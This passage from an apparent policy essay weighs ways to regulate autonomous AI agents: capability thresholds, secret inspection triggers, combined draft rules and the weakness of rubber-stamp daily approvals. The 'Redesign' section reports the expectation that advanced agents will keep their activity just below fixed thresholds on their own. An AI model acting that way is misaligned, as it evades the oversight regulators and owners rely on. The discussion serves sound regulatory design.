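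Lawmakers who share Cohen and colleagues' distrust of safety tests could license split systems whose planners have ordinary ability and ban those whose planners exceed a capability threshold. They would still have to decide where to set the threshold.

### Redesign

People will adapt to whatever officials measure. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to do the same without being told to, by keeping their activity just below any fixed threshold. They recommend hidden triggers that change over time, like those financial auditors use.

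Hidden triggers suit monitoring better than law, because people can't obey a limit they don't know. Lawmakers can publish what the law requires and keep secret only how officials choose whom to inspect. An owner would know that the program needs daily approval, but not whether running time, spending or a customer's complaint might prompt an inspection.

Combining the drafts would also reduce what operators gain from redesigning their systems. The reworded orchestrator duty could be the main rule. The aggregation rule would measure time from the last real approval and treat people who run a program together as one operator. A purpose offence would apply to operators who knowingly arrange their systems to keep the unattended work going, and to consultants who knowingly help them. The capability test would trigger an investigation, but not a penalty.

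Under this combination, the owner who had never heard of the law would get an order to approve the program's plans every day, and the managers who rebuilt their agent could face prosecution. The payroll company and the architects could carry on as before. The European Commission's draft guidelines, which count AI services together based on their effect on a decision about one person, would still be needed to cover the company that screens job applicants, because its programs finish within an hour.

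The daily approval remains the weakest part. An owner could click a button without reading anything, and the log would show the same approvals as a careful owner's. Inspectors could ask the owner to explain a recent decision or check how long approvals took. Lawmakers could make the operator liable for anything a reasonable reader of the plans would have stopped, such as the sale of the recalled lamps. That would give the owner a reason to read the plans, but liability applies only after something has gone wrong.
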